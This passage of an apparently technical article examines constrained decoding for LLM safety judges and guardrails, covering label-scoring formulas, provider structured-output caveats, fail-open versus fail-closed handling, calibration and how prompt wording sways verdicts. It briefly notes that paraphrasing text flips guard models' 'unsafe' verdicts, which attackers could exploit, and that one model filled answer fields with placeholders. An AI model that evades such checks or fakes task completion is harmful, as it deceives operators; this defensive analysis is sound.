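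This happened because the model gave 0 and 1 about the same probability as the first digit. Both can start a permitted string, so masking left them about equally likely. Once the model had produced a 0, the grammar forced it to continue to 00000, which breaks the instruction and which the model would almost never have produced without the constraint.

The correction is to weight each token by what Park and colleagues call expected future grammaticality, written *c*. This is the probability that the model, if it continued freely after that token, would complete a permitted output:

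$$Q(t_k \mid x, t_{<k}) = \frac{p(t_k \mid x, t_{<k})\; c(t_{\le k})}{\sum_v p(v \mid x, t_{<k})\; c(t_{<k}, v)}$$

In the invented example, *c* is 1 after "benign" and 0.10 after "malicious", so the weighted probabilities are 0.30 and 0.04. The final probability of "benign" is 0.30 ÷ 0.34, or 88%, the same as under whole-label scoring. Ordinary masking treats *c* as 1 for any token that could lead to a permitted output, however unlikely the model is to complete one.

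For most grammars, software cannot compute *c* exactly, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of far too many continuations. Rejection sampling avoids this by letting the model write freely and discarding every output that breaks the grammar. The remaining outputs have the right probabilities, but the method is impractical when the model rarely writes a permitted output. Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, which generates constrained outputs repeatedly, records how much probability the mask removed along each path, and lowers its estimates of *c* accordingly. These estimates approach the true values over many samples, but the first sample is no better than one from ordinary masking.

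Later methods try to avoid that repeated sampling. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar to estimate *c* from the candidate token and the position that the constraint software has already worked out. In tests on logical expressions and database queries, the new method's outputs departed from the correct distribution four to five times less than masking's and about ten times less than ASAp's, averaged across the grammars. This suggests that ASAp did worse than plain masking in these tests, so it may need more samples to converge than a live service can collect. ASAp also ran up to 20 times slower than masking, while the new method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking.

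*GrammarRL* (2026) instead retrains the language model to work within a given grammar. Across three structured-output tasks and three model sizes, retraining improved results by an average of 9.8 points over greedy constrained decoding, without increasing the computation needed to generate each answer.

A judge with a short list of labels doesn't need these approximations. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) lists finite output sets among the cases where software can compute the correction exactly by enumeration. For three labels, the program only has to compute three probabilities and divide each by their sum.

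### Scoring whole labels

Cook and Song apply this approach to ordinary text classification. For each input, they build a prefix tree of the labels and record the model's original probability for every token in it, so they can compare several scoring rules on the same probabilities.

Each label's score includes the end-of-answer token. Without it, the score for "benign" would also count the probability of longer answers that start with that word, such as "benign-looking but dangerous". If the prompt asks for JSON, the opening part of the object is supplied to the model, and the closing quotation mark and brace count as part of the ending.

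Scoring every token of every label is slow for long lists, so Cook and Song also test a shortcut that scores only the positions where at least two labels diverge. On their three largest label sets, this cut the number of steps by 88% to 96%. The shortcut can bring back some of the distortion because it leaves out the probability of forced tokens. If the invented judge's list contained only "benign" and "malicious script", "script" would be the only permitted token after "malicious". The shortcut would leave out its probability of 0.05, compare 0.40 for "malicious" with 0.30 for "benign", and choose the malicious label. Full scoring would compare 0.02 with 0.30 and choose "benign". In Cook and Song's tests, however, the shortcut had the same average accuracy as full scoring.

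Whole-label scoring can also favour short labels, because each extra token multiplies the score by a probability of at most one. One adjustment is to divide each label's total log probability by its number of tokens before comparing labels. The table shows the results for the invented judge, calculated without the end-of-answer token.

| Scoring rule | "benign" | "malicious script" | "malicious link" |
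|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step masking | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| Whole labels | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| Whole labels, adjusted for length | 51% | 24% | 24% |

(Rounding means that some rows do not add up to 100%.)

With the length adjustment, "benign" scores slightly higher than the two malicious labels combined. The adjustment has no basis in the model's probabilities, so whether it helps depends on the task.

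The rules disagree sharply on the numbers in this example, but Cook and Song found little difference between them on real tasks. Greedy masking, the probabilities from step-by-step masking and whole-label scoring all had an average accuracy of 0.723 across nine models and five datasets. None of the datasets concerned security, and rules with the same average accuracy can still disagree on individual inputs. A developer whose labels have several tokens can run both rules on a sample of real messages and check where they disagree. The choice of rule matters more for the confidence scores than for the labels.

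### Local software and provider features

Constrained decoding has to run wherever the model generates its tokens. A developer who runs an openly downloadable model can use a library such as Outlines or turn on the feature in an inference server, the software that runs a model and answers requests. vLLM is a widely used open-source server, and its documentation page *Structured outputs* lists five kinds of constraint: a list of choices, a regular expression, a JSON schema, a context-free grammar, and a schema that applies only between certain tags in the text. A judge with two labels needs only the list of choices. vLLM passes the constraint to a separate component called a backend, which it selects automatically by default.

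The backends differ in speed and in how they represent the constraint. An older blog post, *Structured Decoding in vLLM*, compares Outlines with XGrammar, which uses pushdown automata. In the version of vLLM at the time, building the finite-state machine for one request delayed other requests in the same batch. Adding XGrammar made token generation up to five times faster under heavy load. The post also reports that another backend, lm-format-enforcer, failed to enforce the format in some tests with long inputs. A software bug can break the guarantee even if the method is sound. More recently, *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports preparing grammars 17.71 times faster than earlier methods.

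OpenAI and Anthropic offer constrained decoding in their paid services. The developer sends a schema with each request, and the provider enforces it. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the service compiles the schema into a grammar that constrains sampling. The first request with a new schema takes longer, and the service then keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. This method works token by token, so the distortion of multi-token labels can presumably occur here too. A developer running a model locally can read the token probabilities and score whole labels instead.

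Anthropic also adds text to the system prompt that explains the required format, so turning the feature on changes the model's input as well as its permitted output. A developer who compares verdicts with and without the feature is testing both changes at once. Databricks' *Structured outputs* describes a similar practice and calls it "prompt injection", but the term doesn't refer to an attack here.

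OpenAI's *Structured outputs* requires the top level of a schema to be an object, so a judge cannot return the bare word "safe" and has to put it in a field such as "verdict". Every field must be marked as required. A schema can have up to 1,000 `enum` values, far more than a security judge is likely to need. OpenAI's older JSON mode ensures valid JSON but does not enforce a schema, so a judge could return a verdict outside the fixed list, such as "probably fine".

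### Exceptions to the guarantee

Providers document several situations in which a constrained request does not return a permitted label. Refusals are the most relevant to security, because the text under review is often hostile. When an OpenAI model refuses a request for safety reasons, the response contains a separate refusal field. Anthropic's refusals take precedence over the schema, so the text may not match it. Anthropic's API still returns the status code for a successful request, and only the stop reason, a field that records why generation ended, identifies the refusal, so a program that checks only for errors would miss it. Blocking the message is the cautious response, but a refusal does not mean the model judged the message malicious, since a harmless article about malware might also cause one.

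Anthropic warns that a schema field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

The token limit can cut an answer short under any form of constrained decoding. Willard and Louf's algorithm stops at a maximum length whether or not the answer is complete, and both OpenAI and Anthropic warn of the same problem. A judge might stop after `{"verdict": "mal`, which contains only permitted tokens but is neither valid JSON nor a label. Anthropic recommends retrying with a higher limit. OpenAI also warns, in its guidance on JSON mode, that a content filter can stop generation and leave the object incomplete. A program should check why generation ended before it reads the verdict and, if the answer is incomplete, fail open or closed according to the developer's policy.

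Changes in capitalisation are harder to notice. Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of `enum` values, and says the first letter of a word after a space is the most likely to change. A judge with the label "malicious link" could return "malicious Link", with a normal stop reason and no error. A program that looks for an exact match will treat this answer as unknown, and will let the message through if it allows unknown answers. Anthropic advises ignoring case when comparing values.

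Anthropic's service can also reorder fields, putting required ones before optional ones. If a schema lists an optional explanation before a required verdict, the model will produce the verdict first. A developer who wants the explanation first has to make both fields required.

Some schemas contain rules that a provider cannot enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic return an error when a schema uses an unsupported feature, and Anthropic also rejects schemas that are too complex or take more than 180 seconds to compile. These errors usually appear during development, but Anthropic's programming tools can hide the problem. For example, a schema might require a risk score between 0 and 100. Anthropic's service does not support numerical limits, so most of these tools remove them from the schema and mention them in the field's description instead. The model can still return 140. Some of the tools then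 check the finished answer against the original schema and catch the error, as an ordinary validator would.

OpenAI enforces numerical limits, except for fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own data. Databricks does not enforce limits on the length or size of objects and arrays. A developer who moves a judge to another model or provider can therefore lose part of the schema's guarantee without changing the schema.

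## What a forced label guarantees, and what it hides

Constrained decoding guarantees that a judge's completed reply is one of the labels on the developer's list, but not that the label fits the message. A valid format can also hide a model's failure to do its task. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) used a grammar to make gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, answer competition mathematics problems in XML, a tagged format. Its accuracy was 59 points lower than when it answered freely. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which the grammar accepted because it allowed almost any text there. A list of labels would exclude such a placeholder, but the model would then have to produce a real label without having worked on the problem, and the reply would not show that.

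### The accuracy inequality

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a proof that forcing a format by masking cannot lower a model's expected accuracy if two conditions hold. The prompt, the required format and any reasoning the model has already written must be the same with and without the mask, and the mask must allow the right answer. Developers often assume that forcing a format does make a model less accurate.

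Let *x* be the prompt, *r* the reasoning and *y*\* the right answer. Without a mask, the model gives the right answer with probability *p*(*y*\* | *x*, *r*). Masking divides this by the product of the *Z* values, the shares of probability that the model gave to allowed tokens at each step towards the right answer:

$$q(y^* \mid x, r) = \frac{p(y^* \mid x, r)}{\prod_k Z_k} \;\ge\; p(y^* \mid x, r), \qquad 0 < Z_k \le 1$$

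No *Z* can be greater than one, so the division never lowers the probability of the right answer. It raises that probability whenever the mask removes a token that had some probability at a step on the way to the right answer. Expected accuracy on one input is the chance that a sampled reply is right, so masking cannot lower it for any single input or for the average over many.

Suppose a judge reads a hostile message and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, "safe" 0.20 and everything else 0.20. The two labels' total probability, *Z*, is 0.80, so masking raises the chance of the right verdict from 60% to 75% and the chance of the wrong verdict from 20% to 25%. Among replies that contain a label, the error rate is 25% with or without masking.

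The inequality also holds for labels with several tokens. In the earlier example with three labels, step-by-step masking favoured the two malicious ones but also raised the probability of "benign", so a correct answer became more likely even if the message was harmless.

The proof concerns sampling, but a similar argument works for greedy decoding. If the model's reply without the mask would have been exactly the right label, each token of that label was the most probable in the whole vocabulary at its step, and it remains the most probable after the mask removes other tokens. Greedy masking therefore cannot turn a correct reply in the required format into a wrong one.

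### When the conditions fail

A judge's mask can easily exclude the right answer. The list in that example has no label for a malicious attachment, so the judge cannot accurately label an email that carries one. *Language Models Need Some Space* (2026) reports a related problem in code generation, where constraints that guarantee valid programs often reject some valid ones too. Overly strict constraints can make a model significantly worse at writing code that does what the user asked.

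In a small test by Nguyen and colleagues, four models classified IMDb film reviews using a prompt that asked for exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative". Forcing the reply to be one of those words left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it from 94.6% to 94.8% for the fourth. When the models could reply only with substitutes that the prompt had not mentioned, such as "Good" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for content filtering because the models still conveyed the right sentiment most of the time. The drop is also a reason for anyone building a judge to use the same labels in the prompt and the mask.

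The proof also requires the model to reason the same way with and without the mask. This holds if the model reasons freely and the mask applies only to the final label, but not if the mask forces an immediate verdict from a judge that would normally write a paragraph first. The proof then no longer guarantees the inequality, and the mask could raise or lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that constraining the reasoning itself can help or hurt. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on mathematics, but it made one model, Qwen3.5-4B, 6.6% worse on a set of competition problems.

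### The dispute over lost accuracy

The belief that format restrictions harm accuracy comes in large part from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models of the time on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. Reasoning performance fell under format restrictions, and stricter restrictions generally did more harm. Classification performance stayed about the same or improved. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for instance, was much better at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses when it had to reply in JSON. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers led to fewer mistakes in choosing one.

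Unreadable replies do not explain the losses in reasoning, because a second language model extracted the answers. When asked to join the last letters of several words, Llama 3 8B scored 38 points lower in JSON than in plain text, although only about 0.15% of its JSON replies were unreadable. The order of the fields explains part of the loss. In OpenAI's JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every reply to the letter task, so it answered before reasoning. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Without a mask, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7% on school mathematics when the prompt asked for JSON and about 49% when the prompt also specified the fields.

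Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found a similar split between tasks in eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Models tuned to follow instructions did worse when they had to generate text inside a JSON object. On a reading test, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 81.1% to 73.7%. Classification was steadier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, nine of the eleven models changed by less than 5 points, but Phi-3 fell from 67.4% to 55.4% and Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 54.4% to 41.0%. Scores changed more on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where five models moved by more than 5 points, some up and some down.

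These classification results are weaker evidence about forced labels than they appear. Schall and de Melo computed the likelihood of each candidate answer without masking anything, and for the "constrained" setting they put the opening of a JSON object before the answer. The model therefore chose from a fixed list in both settings, and the comparison measured the effect of the JSON wrapper. A developer who wants to know whether a free verdict is better than a forced one needs a different test.

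Schall and de Melo used a mask in the reading test, but they also chose the best prompt separately for each setting. When they kept the ordinary prompt and added the mask, the results varied widely. The untuned version of Mistral-7B scored 4.6%, compared with 71.5% when the prompt explained the format. The tuned version lost only about 3 points, and Phi-3 gained almost 7. A developer who adds a mask to an existing judge should therefore also test a prompt that describes the new format.

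Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by testing the same format-requesting prompt with and without a mask. Across six open models, the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Masking their JSON did not cause large losses either, although gpt-5.4-nano collapsed in XML.

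Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that unequal prompts and formats explain most of the reported losses. But they find that masking helps, while Lee and colleagues find that it slightly hurts. Much of this difference comes from how the two teams scored malformed replies. Lee and colleagues first tried to read the answer in the required format, then searched the text for it if that failed. With this fallback, masking raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% without raising accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues had no fallback, so they counted every malformed reply as wrong.

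The stricter rule can have a very large effect on scores. When the prompt asked for JSON, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school mathematics without a mask and 86.7% with one. The share of replies that the code could read rose from 0.2% to 100%, so the higher score does not mean the model got better at arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues describe two common kinds of failed reply in their JSON tests. One puts the JSON after a long explanation, and the other wraps it in Markdown code marks. A slightly more tolerant parser could read both. Nguyen and colleagues accept that counting these replies as failures may seem harsh, but argue that neither follows the format in the prompt.

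Some of the gains from constraining output come from more than readability. On the letter task, limiting the answer to exactly four letters raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%, while a mask that enforced only the JSON format made no difference. The stricter mask used the known length of the answer, so it could correct replies with missing letters or stray spaces. A list of labels also uses knowledge about the answer, but it corrects little when the judge already replies with one of the labels, as in the IMDb test.

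*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes a case in which masking helps under one scoring rule but not another. Ray tested three models, each with fewer than 3 billion parameters, on several tasks, including logic questions with the answer "true" or "false". The last row of the table is the valid answers minus the right ones.

| Result on the true-or-false task | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced by a mask |
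|---|---|---|
| Right answer, including malformed replies | 36.8% | 33.3% |
| Right answer in valid form | 27.2% | 33.3% |
| Wrong answer in valid form | 6.1% | 66.7% |

The mask lowered accuracy by the first measure and raised it by the second. A coin toss would score about 50%, so neither setting produced a competent judge. But with the mask, the number of wrong answers that a program would accept without raising an error rose about elevenfold. An operator who monitored only the share of valid replies would have seen it improve from a third to 100%.

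Another of Ray's results is harder to reconcile with the proof. He had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn meeting requests into calendar entries. Every reply was valid both with and without a mask, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with the mask. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Under the proof's conditions, only random variation could cause such a drop, so at least one condition must have failed or the software must have had a fault. The mask may have fixed details that the validity check ignored, such as spacing or field order. A developer can check for this kind of problem by running the same judge with and without the mask and reading the cases in which a valid verdict changes.

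Other researchers still blame enforcement during generation. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that this enforcement often disrupts a model's reasoning and leads to well-formatted but wrong answers. It proposes letting the model write a free draft before converting it to the required format. *Thinking Before Constraining*, which has the same first author as the October proof, also warned that constraints can restrict reasoning. The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because the proof applies to a model that has already finished reasoning, and a free draft gives the model the chance to finish.

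The evidence suggests that a mask with a matching prompt has little effect on the accuracy of judges that return only a short label. Cook and Song also found near-equal scores with and without constraints. But none of these comparisons used security inputs. Nguyen and colleagues worked mainly on mathematics and letter puzzles, where an unreadable answer is useless, while in a security system it still leads to an action.

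### Unusable replies to hostile messages

Suppose a judge screens 1,000 hostile messages and gives unusable replies to 40 of them. A parser that fails closed blocks all 40. Constrained decoding would instead produce a label for each one. If 70% of those labels are right, the program blocks 28 of the 40 and lets 12 through.

Under the scoring rule in the proof, all 40 unusable replies count as wrong, so the forced choice adds 28 right verdicts and raises accuracy by 2.8 points. But the system also lets through 12 attacks that it would have stopped before. These results are consistent because accuracy measures verdicts rather than what happened to the messages.

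The forced choice looks better if harmless messages are included. Suppose the judge also screens 1,000 harmless messages, gives unusable replies to 40 of them, and is again right 70% of the time when forced. The table shows what happens to the 80 messages that received unusable replies.

| Treatment of the 80 messages | Attacks let through | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Parser that fails closed | 0 | 40 |
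| Parser that fails open | 40 | 0 |
| Forced choice, right 70% of the time | 12 | 12 |

The forced choice makes 24 mistakes and each parser makes 40. An operator who considers one missed attack as bad as one refused harmless message should prefer the forced choice. If a missed attack could expose a company's customer records, the operator may prefer to refuse 28 more harmless messages to stop 12 more attacks. For a system that fails open, switching to the forced choice would stop 28 more attacks but raise 12 more false alarms.

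The 70% figure is the uncertain part of this calculation. The judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to it, because the judge gave no usable verdict on these messages when it could reply freely. The messages may be unusually ambiguous, or the model may have answered well but added an unexpected heading. To measure this figure, a developer can collect these messages, have people label them, and test the forced judge on that set alone.

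The rate of unusable replies can help identify attacks. If 4% of hostile messages produce unusable replies but only 0.2% of harmless ones do, a parser that fails closed stops 40 of every 1,000 attacks and wrongly blocks 2 of every 1,000 harmless messages. When a label is forced, the program can no longer detect this difference. The developer could still record it by running the free and forced judges side by side, which requires an extra model call.

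### Probability outside the list

Forced labels can also give a false impression of confidence. Suppose a judge reads a short, vague email and gives "malicious" a probability of 0.03 and "benign" 0.01. The remaining 0.96 goes to replies such as "not enough information". If only the two labels are allowed, their total probability, *Z*, is 0.04. Renormalisation divides 0.03 by 0.04, so the reported probability of "malicious" is 75%.

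Suppose the same judge reads another email and gives "malicious" 0.72, "benign" 0.24 and everything else 0.04. *Z* is 0.96, and the masked probability of "malicious" is again 75%. The program receives the same label and score for both emails, although without the mask the judge would nearly always have declined to classify the first. Greedy decoding would return "malicious" every time for both.

The 75% is the probability that the judge replies "malicious", given that it replies with one of the two labels. It is not the judge's original probability for that reply, and it does not mean that three in four such emails are malicious.

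A developer who can read the original token probabilities could record *Z* alongside the label and send emails with a low *Z* to a human. However, a low *Z* does not always indicate doubt. A judge that would otherwise have written "Malicious" with a capital letter, or started with a Markdown symbol, might also give little probability to the exact token "malicious". The developer could check the most probable excluded tokens to see why *Z* was low.

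### Synonyms and overconfidence

The excluded tokens may also include words that support one of the labels. If the judge gives "harmful" a high probability, a mask that allows only "malicious" and "benign" discards that probability. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, call this loss "renormalisation bias" and identify it as a primary source of overconfidence in models that classify text without extra training.

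Their correction, Semantic Softmax, starts with the 50 most probable tokens before masking. It measures how similar each token's embedding is to that of each label, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. It subtracts a threshold of 0.8 and treats negative results as zero. The result is the weight *w* of token *v* for label *l*:

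$$P_{\text{sem}}(l \mid x) = \frac{\sum_v p(v \mid x)\,w(v,l)}{\sum_{l'}\sum_v p(v \mid x)\,w(v,l')}, \qquad w(v,l)=\max(0,\cos(E_v,E_l)-0.8)$$

The label's own token has a similarity of 1 and a weight of 0.2. A close synonym with a similarity of 0.9 would have a weight of 0.1, so its probability would count half as much as the label's. A word with a similarity below 0.8 would have a weight of 0.

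Badhe and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), using two English datasets. GoEmotions contains Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, many of which overlap, such as "admiration" and "approval". Civil Comments contains online comments with toxicity scores based on several people's judgements, and the researchers chose comments on which those people disagreed.

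On Civil Comments, the correction reduced expected calibration error from 0.482 to 0.108 for Qwen and from 0.395 to 0.092 for Phi. On GoEmotions, Qwen's error fell from 0.574 to about 0.07. In one example, human raters gave the comment "I would just mute this troll" an average toxicity of 0.70. Ordinary masking gave it 0.94, and the corrected score was 0.72.

The corrected scores also separated the classes better, with AUROC rising by between 0.012 and 0.098 in all four combinations of model and dataset. Shrinking every score towards the middle can improve calibration without improving the ranking, so the synonyms appear to have added some information. However, Badhe and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary masking, so their results do not show how much of the better calibration a simpler adjustment would have achieved. The models were still not good classifiers after correction,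 and their highest macro-F1 on GoEmotions was 0.267.

The method is sensitive to its settings. In a separate test with 50 tokens, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 increased the calibration error from about 0.11 to 0.18. The method also adds computation, and Badhe and colleagues have not tested it on large models or in other languages. They warn that it could add noise if a model's embeddings do not place related words close together. Security labels could be difficult because opposites often appear in similar contexts. If "safe" and "unsafe" have similar embeddings, some of the probability for one would count towards the other.

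Semantic Softmax would not solve the problem with the vague email either. The words "not enough information" are not synonyms of "malicious" or "benign", so they would probably get a weight of zero. The formula would then divide the remaining probability between the two labels, as ordinary masking does, and the result would again be 75%.

### Adding "uncertain" or "other"

A developer can allow that missing answer by adding a third label, "uncertain". The prompt should explain when to use it, because adding the word only to the mask leaves the model's original probabilities unchanged. Suppose that with the new prompt the judge gives "uncertain" a probability of 0.90 for the vague email, while "malicious" stays at 0.03 and "benign" at 0.01. After masking, "uncertain" has about 96% of the probability and "malicious" about 3%. The program can then ask a human to read the email. The schema in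 Schall and de Melo's reading test similarly allowed an empty value, `null`, for questions that the passage did not answer.

The new label also permits a new error. Besides calling an attack "benign", the judge can now answer "uncertain" to one that a human would recognise at once. That answer is in a valid format, so the parser's rule for unusable replies doesn't apply, and the developer has to decide how the program handles it. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 attacks and returns "malicious" for 900, "uncertain" for 60 and "benign" for 40. The system catches 96% of the attacks if it blocks uncertain messages, but only 90% if it lets them through. If it sends uncertain messages to a human, the result depends on that person's accuracy and on how many harmless messages are in the same queue.

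Ordinary accuracy scores penalize the "uncertain" label, because most test sets mark each message as either dangerous or harmless and so count "uncertain" as wrong. In the inequality, the extra label raises *Z*, so masking adds less to the probability of the right answer. If the vague email was malicious, adding the label cuts the chance of a verdict that counts as right from 75% to 3%. A developer who compared the two judges by accuracy alone would remove the label that revealed the lack of evidence. It is more useful to report how often the judge chooses "uncertain", separately for dangerous and harmless messages, along with its accuracy on the rest.

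A guardrail can instead keep two labels and use a score to decide which messages need review. Badhe and colleagues recommend human review of uncertain outputs when their method is used in public moderation. The model then doesn't have to choose the word "uncertain", but the score must reflect real doubt, and the 75% for the vague email does not.

"Other" covers messages that the judge can assess but that fit none of the listed categories, such as an email with a malicious attachment when the list mentions only scripts and links. The label should still show whether the message is dangerous, so "other malicious" is better than "other", which could cover both an unfamiliar attack and a harmless newsletter. The judge can misuse this label too, for example by returning "other malicious" for an ordinary malicious link. The program would still block the email, but it might not add the link to the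 company's blocklist, and the same link could arrive again in a message that the judge calls benign.

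## How prompts, label names and reasoning change the verdict

A judge's verdict can change even when the message and the permitted verdicts stay the same. Suppose an employee asks ABC Company's chatbot, "Why does `print("hello"` give a syntax error?" The correct verdict depends on the policy in the judge's prompt. The verdict the judge returns can also depend on the names and order of the labels, whether the model reasons before answering, and which run or model version produced it.

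### The wording of the policy

Under NVIDIA's short sample prompt, the judge should answer "no" and let the programming question through, because the question would not make a language model break moderation policies. The long prompt includes "it contains code or asks you to execute code" among its ten grounds for blocking. The question contains code, so a judge that follows this rule should answer "yes", and the employee gets a refusal. Each verdict is correct under its own policy. A company whose chatbot helps programmers would need to delete the rule.

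The long prompt also contains a conflict. NVIDIA begins it with an instruction to allow any input that is not "harmful, explicit or abusive", which would allow the programming question. The later instruction to treat the ten grounds as strict rules only suggests that the ban on code takes priority, so two models could resolve the conflict differently.

The sample prompts for checking answers differ in a similar way. The short one covers only illegal, unethical or harmful content, while the long one also requires the answer to be helpful and to address the user's input. If the chatbot answered the programming question with the vacation policy, the short prompt would allow the answer and the long one would block it. An operator who uses the long prompt therefore shouldn't count every blocked answer as a security incident.

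Whether a more detailed prompt makes a judge more accurate depends on the model. In March 2026, Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models with five types of prompt:

- The basic prompt describes the task and the two labels, and requires an explanation before the verdict.
- A variant of the basic prompt puts the verdict before the explanation.
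- The detailed prompt adds rules, such as treating harmful information as harmful even if the intent is educational.
- The "chain of thought" prompt adds worked examples to the detailed one.
- The self-assessment prompt has the judge write its own answer to the user's question, compare it with the answer under review, and check its own reasoning.

The 534 test items were mostly other models' replies, which the judges checked for problems such as harmful advice, malicious code and successful jailbreaks. After preliminary rounds, Biskupski and Kleber ran 12 models with three of the prompts on the full set. The highest F1 was 0.96, from GPT-4o with the worked examples.

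The extra guidance helped most of the larger models, but most of the smaller ones did better with the basic or detailed prompt. Biskupski and Kleber put the dividing line at 32 billion parameters in their discussion, with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as an exception, but at 14 billion in their conclusion. A developer therefore can't rely on either figure and has to test several prompts on the chosen model.

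The 0.96 is probably optimistic. It is the best of 36 combinations of model and prompt on the same items, and one person labelled them all. Only 34 items were jailbreaks. The average also gives less weight to categories with more unusable replies. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about how newer models respond to detailed prompts.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Rephrasing a rule should not change a judge's verdicts, although changing the rule itself should change some of them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested both kinds of change. Its judges read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then labelled the record "safe" or "unsafe". A separate model rephrased the policies by changing the sentence structure, replacing phrases such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moving exceptions into a section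 at the front. Three people checked that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning, including its scope, exceptions and threshold for a violation.

Some verdicts change even when a judge reads the same prompt twice. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract this rerun rate from the share of verdicts that change after a rewrite *T*:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T) = P_{\text{flip}}(T) - P_{\text{rerun}}$$

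If a rewrite changes 9% of verdicts and a rerun changes 6%, the excess is 3 percentage points. The table compares this excess with the effect of replacing a strict policy with a lenient one.

| Judge | Changed on rerun | Excess change after an equivalent rewrite | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
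| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

The excess is statistically significant for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek, at 9.1 points. Half of the items in the main test set were deliberately ambiguous. On the clear items alone, the excess was still 2.7 to 6.5 points for the four smaller judges.

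In Weng and colleagues' results, the lenient policy changed more than four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did for every judge. Nearly all of the changes under the lenient policy were from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have been. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The judges respond to what a policy means, but its phrasing adds a smaller error that an ordinary accuracy score would not reveal.

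Even irrelevant text in a prompt can change a judge's verdict. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and notes from a review committee to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". A developer who adds a revision date to a judge's prompt should therefore retest the judge as if a rule had changed.

### Judges that ignore the policy

A judge can also respond too little to its policy. *LPG* (2026) reports a test in which researchers deleted from the prompt only the rule that an example broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model, switched in only 36%. This suggests that DynaGuard partly relied on ideas of harm from its training. If so, such a model might still block the programming question after NeMo's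 ban on code is deleted.

Biskupski and Kleber also found that guard models adapted poorly to new criteria. Every specialised model they tested did worse on average than the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B, and ShieldGemma's performance was close to random guessing. However, IBM's Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen2.5 7B in four of the six categories within its intended use.

Guard models can also be sensitive to the wording of the text under review. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), rephrasing text without changing its meaning reversed between 36% and 75% of guard models' confident "unsafe" verdicts, but less than 1% of their confident "safe" verdicts. Several of the rates for "unsafe" verdicts are round numbers, such as 50% and 75%, so there may have been few of these verdicts to test. These were ordinary paraphrases, and an attacker could search for more effective wording.

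### The names and order of labels

NVIDIA shows how a developer can adapt Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B to an electronics shop's chatbot. The sample policy bans questions about competitors' prices. The prompt keeps the labels "harmful" and "unharmful" but redefines "harmful" as off-topic, so the judge should label a polite question about a competitor's television "harmful". If the judge fell back on the word's usual meaning, it would label the question "unharmful" and the program would allow it. NVIDIA publishes no measurements of how often this happens. Labels such as "off-topic" and "on-topic" would avoid the conflict, though a guard model may be less reliable with labels it did not learn in training.

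New label names may also require a new parser. NVIDIA's sample parser for custom labels treats an unreadable reply as safe, while the model's standard parser treats it as harmful. A developer who copies the sample unchanged would therefore have a check that fails open.

Some developers number or letter the options and have the judge reply with "A" or "B". Researchers have known since 2023 that models can favour certain letters or positions regardless of the options' content. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises that early work, which identified the letters themselves as one main cause. According to *GYROval* (2026), researchers still disagree about which option models favour, with some finding a bias towards "A" and others towards the most recent option.

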